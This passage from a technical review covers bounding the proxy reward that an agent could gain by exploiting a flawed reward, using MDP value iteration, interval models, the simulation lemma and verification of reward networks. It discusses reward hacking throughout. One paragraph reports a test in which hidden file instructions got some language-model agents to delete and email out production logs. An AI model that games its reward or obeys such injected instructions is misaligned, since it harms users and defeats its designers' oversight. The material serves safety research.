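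A smaller tolerance does not remove the problem. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, report that most model checkers for random systems use a default tolerance of 10⁻⁶. If each attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻⁹, the first round changes the value from 0 to 10⁻⁷ and the program stops, although the true maximum is 100. A rule that compares the change with the current value does better, but it stops at about 0.1 after about a million rounds. Stopping when the change is small can therefore miss rare exploits. Hartmanns and Kaminski note that this rule works well on most existing test cases, which is why tools have relied on it.

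With a discount factor γ, the remaining error is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest change in the last round (99 times when γ = 0.99). Adding that amount to the values gives a valid upper bound.

Without a discount, interval iteration runs a second calculation that starts with values at least as high as the true ones, and the update keeps them that way. In the example with a success chance of 0.01, an upper value that starts at 200 falls to 199, then 198.01. After 528 rounds the upper value is 100.5 and the lower value is 99.5, so the program can stop with a known bound on the error. Designers who need only an upper bound can stop at any round and use the current upper value.

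However, the upper values can get stuck. Suppose the agent can also wait, which earns no reward and leaves the state unchanged. If the upper value of the current state is 200, waiting appears to be worth 200 because it leads back to the same state. The update therefore leaves the value at 200 forever, so the bound is sound but never improves. The same happens in any group of states where the agent can circulate forever without reward, which researchers call an end component. Model checkers can merge such a group into one state and keep only the actions that lead out of it, but this takes extra memory.

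The repair is easy to get wrong in more complicated models. Grobelna and colleagues report that, in games where two players move at the same time, an earlier stopping rule sometimes returned supposed upper bounds that were below the true values, and another failed to converge when the game had end components.

Interval iteration also needs a valid starting point, and the known methods for rewards give very high ones. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) avoids this by computing upper bounds during the iteration. Hartmanns and Kaminski instead guess an upper bound by running ordinary value iteration and raising the result slightly, then test the guess by applying the update again. If no value rises, the guess is a certificate. In the example, a guess of 60 fails because the update raises it to 60.4, while a guess of 101 passes because an attempt is worth 100.99 and waiting is worth 101. The test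 works despite the option to wait, so this method does not have to remove end components. It may need many guesses if the result of ordinary value iteration is far from the true value.

Rounding errors can still push a computed value below the true one. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) handles them by proving the algorithm correct for real numbers and then implementing it with floating-point arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction.

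### Letting the agent choose or foresee chance

All these calculations visit every state, which is impossible in large problems. Planning relaxations can help here too, if we first let the agent choose the outcomes of its random actions. *Classical Planning in MDP Heuristics* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010) describes the all-outcomes determinization, which replaces each random action with one deterministic action for each possible outcome. For example, "attempt the exploit" becomes "attempt and succeed" and "attempt and fail", and the agent can pick either.

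The best plan in the determinized problem earns exactly the possible-path bound, because every deterministic plan matches a run that has some chance of happening. This is also an upper bound on any expected return. Delete relaxation and abstraction then apply as before. But determinization ignores how likely each outcome is. It gives 100 whether an attempt succeeds once in a hundred times or once in a billion. If each of the cleaning robot's drops misses the bin half the time, its bound stays at 5, although five drops in a row succeed in only 1 of 32 cases.

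Kolobov and colleagues wanted estimates to guide a search for low-cost plans. Solving the determinized problem in full gave better estimates than also ignoring the facts that actions delete, but calling a planner for every state took too long. So they stored the conditions under which each plan works and reused the plan's cost in other states where those conditions hold. On large problems in five of six domains, this needed far less memory than the cruder estimate. The stored estimates are not sound bounds, because the planner may miss the best plan or run out of time. A designer bounding reward would have to solve the determinized problem exactly or relax it further.

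A tighter relaxation lets the agent know random outcomes in advance but not choose them. In the example with honest work, such an agent knows which attempts would succeed. If at least one would, it makes one such attempt and works for the other nine steps, earning 109. Otherwise it works for all ten steps and earns 10. Its average reward is 10 + 99 × 0.0956 ≈ 19.5, well below the possible-path bound of 109 but almost twice the true maximum of 10. This average is an upper bound on the true maximum because the agent can ignore what it knows and follow any ordinary policy.

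*Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) used the same idea to choose actions. Its planner outperformed several others on many problems, but the paper also gives examples where it goes wrong. Foreknowledge can make an action look better than it is. For example, a bet on a coin toss is a sure win for someone who knows how the coin will land. This makes hindsight a risky way to choose actions, but the bound still holds.

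Designers can tighten the bound by penalizing the agent for using its knowledge of future outcomes. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) introduced the general method. A review by Brown and Smith (2022) traces it to the pricing of American options, which can be exercised at any time before they expire. A holder who knew future prices would exercise at the best moment, so the average payoff with that knowledge is at least the option's value. Brown and Smith warn that such bounds are often weak without a penalty.

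*Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) gives a common recipe for the penalty. Take any estimate W of the value of each state. At every step, charge the agent

[r + W(s′)] − E[r + W(s′)],

where r and s′ are the actual reward and next state, and E is the average over what could have happened after the same action. (With a discount, W(s′) gets a factor γ.) An ordinary agent pays nothing on average, because its good and bad surprises cancel out. The penalised problem therefore still gives an upper bound, however poor the estimate W is.

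In the example, let W be the number of steps left. A successful attempt earns 100 minus a penalty of 99, and a failed one earns nothing plus a bonus of 1. Every attempt now earns exactly 1, the same as honest work, so knowing the future gives no advantage and the bound falls from 19.5 to 10. If we apply only half the penalty, a successful attempt earns 50.5 and the bound is about 14.7, which is still sound. The full penalty works perfectly here because W equals the true value. In a real problem, designers need a bound because they don't know the true value, so they have to approximate it.

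In *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning*, El Shar and Jiang (2020) build the penalty from a learning agent's current estimates, so the bounds improve as the agent learns. For tasks without a step limit, they replace the discount with a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step, which gives the same expected return but needs only finite simulations. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) uses such bounds in tree search.

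These methods usually estimate the bound by drawing many random futures, finding the best actions for each, and averaging the results. Each future is a deterministic problem, so this can work where dynamic programming over all states cannot. But the average of a sample may be too low. With ten sampled futures of the original exploit, there is a 37% chance that none contains a success, and the estimated bound is then 0 instead of 9.56. To get a sound bound, designers must add a margin for this error. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 sampled futures with returns between 0 and 100 need a margin of about 1.5 for 99% confidence. The margin is proportional to the largest possible return, so designers still need a possible-path bound to calculate it.

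### Probabilities within a range

So far the transition probabilities have been exact, but an interval MDP gives each one only a lower and an upper limit. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) requires the lower limits for each action to add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, so that some set of probabilities within the limits adds up to exactly 1.

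For a designer who wants to limit proxy reward, the worst case is the one in which the probabilities favour the agent most. The recursion therefore takes a second maximum:

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ maxₚ [ R̂(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)·Vₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where p ranges over all probabilities within the limits. The best p is easy to find. Give every next state its lower limit, then hand out the remaining probability to the next states in order of value, filling each up to its upper limit. If the exploit's chance of success lies between 0.005 and 0.02, the recursion uses 0.02 and the bound is 100 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 18.3.

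Most research on these models makes the opposite assumption, that an opponent who wants the agent to do badly chooses the unknown probabilities, because the usual aim is to guarantee a minimum level of performance. In the example, that assumption gives 4.9, which is not an upper bound because the agent can average 9.56 if the true chance is 0.01. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) distinguishes this adversarial reading from an optimistic one in which the agent controls the uncertainty. A designer who uses standard software to bound proxy reward must select the optimistic reading.

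Without a discount, the bound can become infinite if the lower limit on a transition's probability is zero. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until the episode ends, and the chance of ending at each step is between 0.01 and 0.1. Its expected return is at most 100. If the lower limit were 0, the episode might never end and the bound would be infinite. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition with a positive upper limit also has a positive lower limit, so that the choice of probabilities cannot add or remove transitions.

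Intervals can come from data, which adds the risk that they are wrong, but they also arise when the random system is known exactly and has continuous states. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, study systems whose next state depends on the current state, the action and random noise. They build a finite model as follows:

1. Divide the states into regions and the possible noise values into cells, and find the probability of each cell.
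2. For each region, action and noise cell, compute a set that contains every possible next state.
3. As the upper limit for moving to a region, add up the probabilities of all cells whose sets touch it.
4. As the lower limit, add up the probabilities of all cells whose sets lie entirely inside it.

Over-approximated sets can only widen these intervals, so the model stays sound. But separate intervals lose information about which outcomes go together. One of Gracia and Lahijanian's examples has five equally likely noise cells and six regions in a row. Cell 1 leads to region 1 or 2, cell 2 to region 2 or 3, and so on. Regions 2 and 3 each have an upper limit of 2/5, because two cells can lead to each of them, so the intervals allow the system to enter region 2 or 3 with probability 4/5. But cells 4 and 5 never lead to either region, so the true probability is at most 3/5. If only those two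 regions give a reward of 1, the interval model gives a bound of 4/5, while the correct limit is 3/5.

Their remedy is a set-valued MDP, which keeps the exact probability of each noise cell and gives each cell a set of regions the system might enter. The upper bound on reward is the sum over cells of each cell's probability times the highest value in its set, which is 0.6 here. This is a partial determinization, in which the agent can choose the outcome within a cell but not the cell itself. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same regions and cells, the interval model allows every transition distribution that the set-valued model allows. They also tried adding intervals for groups of regions, which tightened the results, but those models required solving a linear program at every update and took more than six hours on two of the larger problems.

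They tested the models on the probability of reaching a goal safely. In the table, the gap is the average difference between the upper and lower limits on that probability. The time is how long the computer took to find a controller and both limits after building the model.

| Problem | Regions | Gap, interval | Gap, set-valued | Minutes, interval | Minutes, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
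| Vehicle, 2 variables | 901 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 | 4.5 |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 | 24.4 |
| Heating, 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

The set-valued model gave a smaller gap every time. It was faster on the finely divided two-variable problem but slower with three or four variables, where the sets overlap more and the computer has to search through more regions for each cell.

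These results are weaker evidence about upper bounds than the gaps suggest. Each upper limit applies only to the controller the method chose, whereas a bound on proxy reward must cover every policy, so it must also maximise over actions. Most of the improvement also came from the lower limits. For 100 starting regions in the three-variable problem, the average lower limit rose from 0.479 to 0.707, while the upper limit fell only from 0.972 to 0.963. The upper limit had little room to fall further, because the vehicle reached its goal in about 90% of simulations. A rare exploit would be a harder test, since its true probability is close to 0 and even a small excess in the upper limit could make the bound many times too large.

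## Does the bound survive when the dynamics or the reward are learned?

The calculations so far assume that designers know the environment, or at least know limits on its transition probabilities. Often they only have records of what happened when some agent acted, and they fit a model to those records. The highest proxy return in a learned model is a fact about the model. It becomes a bound for the world only after designers add an allowance for the model's error, and this allowance must cover every policy. Write Ĵ_M(π) for the proxy return of policy π in the learned model and B_M for the maximum there. If the two returns of any policy differ by at most E, then

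Ĵ(π) ≤ Ĵ_M(π) + E ≤ B_M + E.

Without this allowance, a learned model can miss a rare exploit, just as a small sample of random futures can. If every recorded attempt at the previous section's exploit failed, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives a maximum of 0 instead of 9.56.

### The simulation lemma

A standard result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a value for E. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it and then improve it. Suppose that the world and the model have the same states and actions, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the reward of any state and action. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two next-state distributions. For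 H steps without a discount, the original lemma gives

E = ε_R·H + δ·H(H − 1)/2.

Reward errors add up across steps, but transition errors increase the allowance more because one wrong transition can change every later reward. An error at the first step can affect H − 1 later rewards, an error at the second step H − 2, and so on, for a total of H(H − 1)/2. The allowance therefore grows with the square of the horizon. With discount factor γ, it is ε_R/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)², which grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

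Over long horizons this formula is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr point out that it lets the model misplace a further share δ at every step, even after the misplaced shares add up to more than the whole probability. They instead track how much probability the two models still have in common, which is at least (1−δ)ᵗ after t steps. This gives

E = H − (1 − ε_R)·(1 − (1−δ)ᴴ)/δ.

For δ = 0.01 and no reward error, the two versions compare as follows:

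| Steps | Largest possible return | Allowance, original lemma | Allowance, improved lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

No smaller allowance is sound in general. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a state it never leaves, but in the model it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. Over 100 steps the agent earns 100 in the world and 63.4 in the model, so the error is 36.6. Lobel and Parr use the same pair of environments to prove that their discounted version is tight. Their policies choose actions based on the current state and step, whereas *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves a simulation lemma for policies that use the whole history.

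For tasks that give a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that errors in the dynamics change the expected reward by at most H·δ. This allowance grows only in proportion to the horizon H, but the largest possible return stays at 1, so the advantage is smaller than it seems. At δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the allowance for a final reward is 1 out of a possible 1, while the original lemma allows 49.5 out of a possible 100 for accumulated reward.

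Errors do not always build up as fast as the lemma permits. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested whether learned simulators amplify small errors in their own state. Simulators trained to predict one step ahead amplified them at a rate of 0.61 per second, while those trained on 32 of their own successive predictions damped them at 1.38 per second. But the simulator released by the robot's developers amplified errors at 0.70 per second and still predicted accurately. These measurements apply only to the trajectories tested, so they can't replace an allowance that has to cover every policy.

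### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies a related problem, in which an agent that plans in a learned model may choose a policy that does worse in the world. It defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. This adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair of rewards.

The result also matches the one for reward hacking. If the policy set contains an open set, exploitation is unavoidable unless one of the models is trivial or the two are equivalent. Restricting the set to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent it. The same proof works for transition models because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so two models that agree on the effect of every small policy change within the open set must agree on all policies.

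Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also considers only those in which the two returns differ by more than ε in each model. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The paper calls this the safe horizon. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. Raising it to 101 with the same ε requires δ = 0.0001, which means a model 100 times as accurate. The paper gives a pair of models that has such a reversal at any longer horizon, so the formula is tight.

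A model can rank policies in the wrong order and still give a valid upper bound. If two policies earn 5 and 4.9 in the model but 4.9 and 5 in the world, the maximum is 5 in both. A model can also rank plans correctly and give a bound that is far too low. If it gives the exploit a success probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, plans with more attempts still rank higher, as they do in the world, but the model's maximum is about 1 and the true maximum is 9.56.

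The two questions share an error term. The proof of the safe horizon takes the discounted allowance from Lobel and Parr and finds the horizon at which it equals ε. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, the allowance is therefore exactly 1, so the model's maximum plus 1 is a sound upper bound whether or not the rankings agree.

### A certificate built from logs

To use the lemma, designers need δ, the largest error over all states and actions. They cannot observe δ directly, and a low average test error doesn't bound it. But they can use statistics to bound the error for each state and action separately.

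In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) do this for language-model agents, which act through tool calls, for example to read or delete a file. Baheri and Wei place a filter between the agent and its tools, and bound the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm within T calls.

They first reduce the agent's transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, such as "the agent can write files" or "an irreversible call has happened". Each combination of answers is one state of a finite model. The actions are types of tool call, including a halt that hands control to a human and safely ends the episode. The filter lists the permitted actions in each state. The calculation then goes as follows:

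1. Before looking at the logs, choose a number n of observations for each pair of state and action, and use exactly the first n. How often a pair appears in a log can depend on earlier outcomes, so the usual statistics fail if the log itself determines n.
2. Estimate the next-state probabilities from these observations.
3. Surround each estimate with a confidence set, which contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the estimate (the sum of the absolute differences) is at most a radius β. If a pair has fewer than n observations, let its set contain every distribution over its possible next states.
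4. Work backwards from the last step, using the worst permitted action and the worst distribution in each set.
5. If the resulting risk is above the budget, forbid another action and repeat step 4.

The radius is

β = √[(2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)·N/α)],

where k is the number of possible next states, N is the number of pairs with an uncertain outcome, and α is the probability with which designers accept that some confidence set misses the truth. With k = 2, N = 100 and α = 0.05, the radius is about 0.129 for 1,000 observations per pair and 0.013 for 100,000.

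Step 4 is a version of the recursion for interval MDPs:

V̄ₖ(s) = maxₐ maxₚ Σ p(s′)·V̄ₖ₋₁(s′).

Here k is the number of steps left, and V̄ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a halt. The worst p is easy to find by moving up to β/2 of the probability from the least risky next states to the riskiest ones.

With confidence 1 − α, the result is an upper bound on the risk from every controller that acts through the filter, including one that uses its whole history, chooses at random or seeks harm. Designers can replace the language model without repeating the calculation. They can also use the same logs to choose the filter, because the confidence sets do not depend on which filter they choose.

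The guarantee depends on assumptions that designers cannot prove from the logs. The predicates must capture everything about the history that affects the next state, although a surcharge can cover small violations of this assumption, as the next section explains. The environment must respond to a call in the same way whichever controller makes it. Designers must also know every possible next state for each call, but they don't need to know the probabilities.

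Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7×7 grid whose true probabilities they knew. The middle nine cells were unsafe, and moves slipped with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the worst controller entered the unsafe area within 16 steps almost every time. From 12,000 logged episodes, they built a filter with a certified risk of 0.072, about eight times its true worst-case risk of 0.009. Ten times as many logs lowered the certified risk to 0.023 for the same filter. When they repeated the process with 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, the true risk was below the certified risk every time.

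The second test used a file system in which a competent scripted agent had completed 4,000 episodes without trying anything harmful. A plug-in model, which treats the observed frequencies as exact, gave unseen hazards a probability of zero. Its certified risk was therefore zero and its filter blocked nothing, yet an adversary caused harm every time. The filter built from the confidence sets blocked the unseen routes to harm by removing 4.2% of the available state-action pairs. With that filter, the adversary did no harm and a competent agent still succeeded in 99% of episodes. A simpler rule, which blocked every pair with fewer than ten observations, was just as safe but removed 80.2% of the pairs.

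Baheri and Wei tested this filter on seven controllers for 150 episodes each. The controllers were the scripted agent and six based on small open-weights language models. In 39 of the 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, some controllers never produced an unsafe outcome, while the worst did in 84.7% of episodes. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes had an unsafe outcome. These results alone show with 95% confidence only that the average unsafe rate was below 0.29% and that each controller's rate was below 2%. The certificate is stronger evidence if its assumptions hold, because it also covers untested controllers.

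The filter did not always lower performance, and it raised one language model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. Without the filter, this model rarely succeeded because it tried to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked this call and the program prompted it again, the model often went back for the confirmation.

### From risk to proxy reward

Baheri and Wei bound a probability of harm. The following bound on proxy reward is inferred from their method and does not appear in their work. Adding the immediate reward R̂(s, a) for each action and starting from V̄₀ = 0 gives the same optimistic recursion as for interval MDPs, with confidence sets in place of the intervals. If every true distribution lies in its confidence set, then V̄ₖ(s) is at least the true maximum expected proxy return from s with k steps left. This holds for k = 0, and each step preserves it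 because the recursion maximises over a set that contains the true distribution. V̄_H is therefore an upper bound on the expected proxy return with confidence 1 − α. If designers permit every action, the bound covers all policies and the agent needs no filter.

The error grows faster than it did for risk. A probability of harm is never above 1, so misplacing a share β/2 of the probability changes it by at most β/2. But if the agent can earn up to 1 per step, its future reward can be as large as the number of steps left, and the same mistake can change the bound by β/2 times that number. The estimate may be wrong by this much, and the confidence set can add the same amount again. Over H steps, the bound can therefore exceed the true maximum by up to

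β·H(H − 1)/2,

compared with β·H for risk. With 100,000 observations per pair and the radius above, this is about 0.6 for 10 steps and 64 for 100 steps. With only 1,000 observations, it is already 5.8 for 10 steps, more than half of the largest possible return.

Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the error. Since β shrinks as 1/√n, keeping the error the same then takes about 16 times as many observations of each pair. Keeping it at the same fraction of the largest possible return takes about four times as many.

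These figures also depend on the logs covering every pair. In the file system, the filter could block actions that were missing from the logs. A designer who wants the highest proxy return of any behaviour has to include those actions, and the recursion then uses the most rewarding of each action's possible next states, which may raise the bound all the way to the trivial one. If the list of next states is incomplete, the bound may instead be too low. In Q\*bert, for example, a designer listing what each jump can do would probably have left out the bug that sent the score to nearly a million.

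### The price of an unseen exploit

Suppose designers know that the exploit would pay 100, but not how likely it is to succeed. They try it n times, with n fixed in advance, and every attempt fails. If the success probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, they can therefore rule out any p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05, which leaves values up to about 3/n. An agent with ten attempts could then still earn the following:

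| Failed test attempts | Highest success probability left | Bound on expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

After 300 failures, the designers still can't rule out an expected reward of about 9.5, almost exactly what the agent can obtain when p = 0.01. Lowering the bound to 1 takes about 3,000 failures. The number of failures needed is roughly three times the reward for success, times the number of attempts the agent has, divided by the target bound. If the exploit gave a reward of a million instead of 100, a bound of 1 would take about 30 million failures.

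The bound depends heavily on the choice of confidence set. With this one pair and two possible outcomes, the L1 radius from the previous method is 0.157 after 300 failures, which allows a success probability of 7.8% and gives a bound of 56 instead of 9.5. Because this radius shrinks with the square root of n, a bound of 1 would take about 1.8 million failures instead of 3,000. The L1 set works for any distribution, but it doesn't use the fact that the exploit never succeeded. For rare exploits, an exact limit for events with no recorded success is a better choice.

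Even the smaller numbers count attempts at this particular exploit. Logs of ordinary behaviour may contain millions of steps and not one attempt.

In a continuous world, an agent may never visit exactly the same state twice, so designers also have to assume something about states they haven't observed. Sağlam and colleagues assume known limits on the noise and a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that, before noise, the same action takes two states a distance d apart to states at most L·d apart. Suppose L = 2, the noise is at most 0.1, and an action moved the system from 1 to 3. Without noise, it would have moved the system to somewhere between 2.9 and 3.1. From 1.2, the same action would lead to somewhere between 2.5 and 3.5 without noise, and between 2.4 and 3.6 with it. Each further observation gives another interval, and the true next state lies in all of them.

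If the designers' guess for L is too low, their sets may leave out states the agent can reach. A glitch that makes the system jump when the agent stands at one exact spot breaks the assumption however large L is. *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction* (Jiang, Zhao and Coogan, 2022) instead fits the unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes, which put an error band around their estimate, and turns the band into an interval MDP. The width of the band also depends on an assumption about how irregular the dynamics can be.

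### Learned reward models

Designers often learn the reward too, by training a neural network to predict people's judgements. If they then train the agent on this network's output, the network is the proxy reward. Any difference between its output and people's real judgements affects how much harm the agent does, but the bound on proxy reward does not have to account for it, because designers can evaluate the network exactly. For the bound, they need the network's largest output over all the inputs the agent can reach.

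A low average error does not guarantee a low error on every input. If an input has probability q in the training data and the average error is ε, the error on that input can be as large as ε/q. For an average error of 0.001 and an input with a probability of one in a billion, this is a million. Ordinary testing would almost never find such an input, but an agent that maximises the network's output may seek it out.

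*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) works out what this means for true reward. It calls a distribution of training data safe if any reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a good policy. More precisely, a policy that is optimal for the reward model must lose no more than a chosen fraction of the true return. The main results are:

- If the data give every state and action some probability, a sufficiently small average error makes them safe. However, the required error depends on the smallest of these probabilities, so it is impractically small in large environments.
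- For any fixed average error, the data are unsafe if some bad policy mostly takes actions that the data barely cover.
- If there are enough bad policies with no behaviour in common, every data distribution is unsafe, because none can cover all of them.

For example, suppose a chatbot can give harmful answers in 1,000 styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. Whatever the data, at least one style has a probability of at most 0.001. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reward model can overrate that style by 5 and still have an average error of at most 0.005. The model then gives its highest reward to a harmful answer.

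The paper also covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and then penalises the agent for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty does not remove the problem if the original model gives some bad answers a low enough probability. These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model can fit the data well, but not that training would produce one, and the researchers acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case.

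Designers can collect new judgements on the inputs the agent finds and retrain the reward model. This reduces the errors on those inputs, but the retrained model's highest output may be on a different input, so they would have to bound that output again.

### Bounding the reward network itself

If the last layer of the network can only produce values between 0 and 1, then 1 per step is an upper bound, but a vacuous one. Methods from neural-network verification can give tighter bounds. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes how they compute conservative bounds on a policy network's output over a set of inputs. The same methods apply to a reward network. To bound the return, designers could enclose the reachable states at each step in a box, bound the network's output over each box, and add up these bounds. This combination is again an inference from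 existing work.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain the main techniques. The simplest replaces each number in the network by an interval and calculates the intervals layer by layer. Suppose a small reward network computes

R̂(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by 0, and the agent can reach any x from 0 to 3. The first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so intervals give an upper bound of 3. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms rise together once x is above 1. Intervals lose this connection.

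Better methods bound each neuron by linear functions of the input, which preserve such connections, and split the problem into cases if the result is still too loose. In the example, they can split at x = 1. The reward is x below that point and x − (x − 1) = 1 above it, so the bound is exactly 1 in both cases. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, and deciding whether a ReLU network has a given property over a set of inputs is NP-complete. A verifier can stop early and still have a sound bound, but the bound may be loose, especially for deeper networks. In tests on networks for recognising handwritten digits, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals in part of the calculation to save memory. This shifted the bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and about 790 in a six-layer one.

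*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for these tools, whose test problems include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But most of the problems concern small changes to a given input. The transformer problems, for instance, use networks that the proposers deliberately kept narrow and only two or three layers deep, and they allow each colour value in an image to change by at most 1/255. A bound on proxy reward would have to cover everything the agent can reach, which is usually a far larger set. Such a bound is most realistic for small networks that read a few physical quantities, such as position and speed.

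Reward models for text are much harder to bound. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier which can only query the network may have to try every sequence in the worst case. Verification therefore needs a set of inputs with a compact formal description, such as all the texts that follow a simple grammar. The resulting bound does not apply to an agent that can write text outside that set.

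## Does the bound survive when the state is only partly observed?

The calculations so far let a policy choose its actions with full knowledge of the state. Real agents usually have only partial information, such as a camera image. If the agent sees less than the model contains, the bound is still sound but may be loose. The designer's model may also leave out facts or actions that matter, and the bound can be false if the agent can use them.

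### An agent with incomplete information

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds observations to an MDP. When action a leads to state s′, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | a, s′) instead of seeing s′. It must choose its next action based on its past actions and observations.

A belief b summarises this history by giving the probability b(s) of each state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

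b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a)·b(s) / Pr(o | b, a),

where the sum covers every state s, and Pr(o | b, a) is the overall probability of observing o. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014) explain in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* that the agent loses nothing by choosing its actions from the belief alone. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. But even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, so a computer can't work through them one by one.

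Designers can avoid computing with belief states by calculating the bound as if the agent saw the full state. The agent could ignore this extra information, just as it could ignore advance knowledge of random outcomes, so having it can't lower the maximum proxy reward the agent can obtain. Any upper bound for the fully observed MDP therefore also holds when the agent observes only part of the state.

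The bound can be very loose, though. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 100 for entering a four-digit code that it has never seen, and it has only one attempt. In the fully observed model, the agent knows the code, so the bound is 100, but the agent's actual best expected return is 100/10,000 = 0.01.

### Revealing the state later

A tighter bound reveals less to the agent. Let V(s) be the maximum expected proxy return from state s in the fully observed MDP. The three standard bounds are:

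- **Fully observed:** Σ b(s)·V(s). The agent sees the state from the start.
- **QMDP:** maxₐ Σ b(s)·Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)·V(s′). The agent chooses its first action from its belief and sees every state after that.
- **Fast informed bound:** maxₐ Σ b(s)·F(s, a), where F(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σₒ maxₐ′ Σ O(o | a, s′)·T(s′ | s, a)·F(s′, a′), with the last sum over s′. The agent learns each state one step late.

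Hauskrecht (2011) proves in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the true maximum is at most the fast informed bound, which is at most the QMDP bound, which is at most the fully observed bound. The proof moves the maximum over actions inside a sum, which can't lower the value because choosing the best action for each state separately earns at least as much as choosing one action for several states together. QMDP is at least as tight as the fully observed bound because it requires a single first action for all states. The fast informed bound is at least as tight as QMDP because it allows a separate second action only for each combination of previous state and observation, rather than for each next state.

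Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) illustrate the differences in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* with a guessing game. The hidden state is x or y with equal probability. The agent can guess, which ends the game and earns 1 if the guess is right. It can also wait, which earns nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. The agent gets no useful observations, and waiting leaves its belief at 50–50, so its best plan is to guess at once. The expected return is 0.5.

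Under the QMDP assumption, the agent waits one step, sees the current state and guesses correctly, so its return is γ. Under the fast informed bound, the agent waits one step and learns only the state it was in before waiting. If it guesses that state, it is right with probability 0.8, so the bound is 0.8γ.

Krale and colleagues tighten this further with what they call the tighter informed bound, which delays the information by two steps. The agent now has to wait twice to learn the starting state. By then, the state is the same as at the start if it switched twice or not at all, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the bound is 0.68γ².

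| Bound | When the agent learns the state | Formula | At γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observed | At once | 1 | 1 |
| QMDP | After its first action | γ | 0.95 |
| Fast informed | One step late | 0.8γ | 0.76 |
| Tighter informed | Two steps late | 0.68γ² | 0.61 |
| True maximum | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Longer delays would tighten the bound further, and in this game a delay of four steps gives exactly 0.5. But the number of beliefs to calculate grows with the delay. Going from two steps to three multiplies the worst-case amount of computation by the square of the number of actions times the square of the number of observations. With 5 actions and 30 observations, that is a factor of 22,500.

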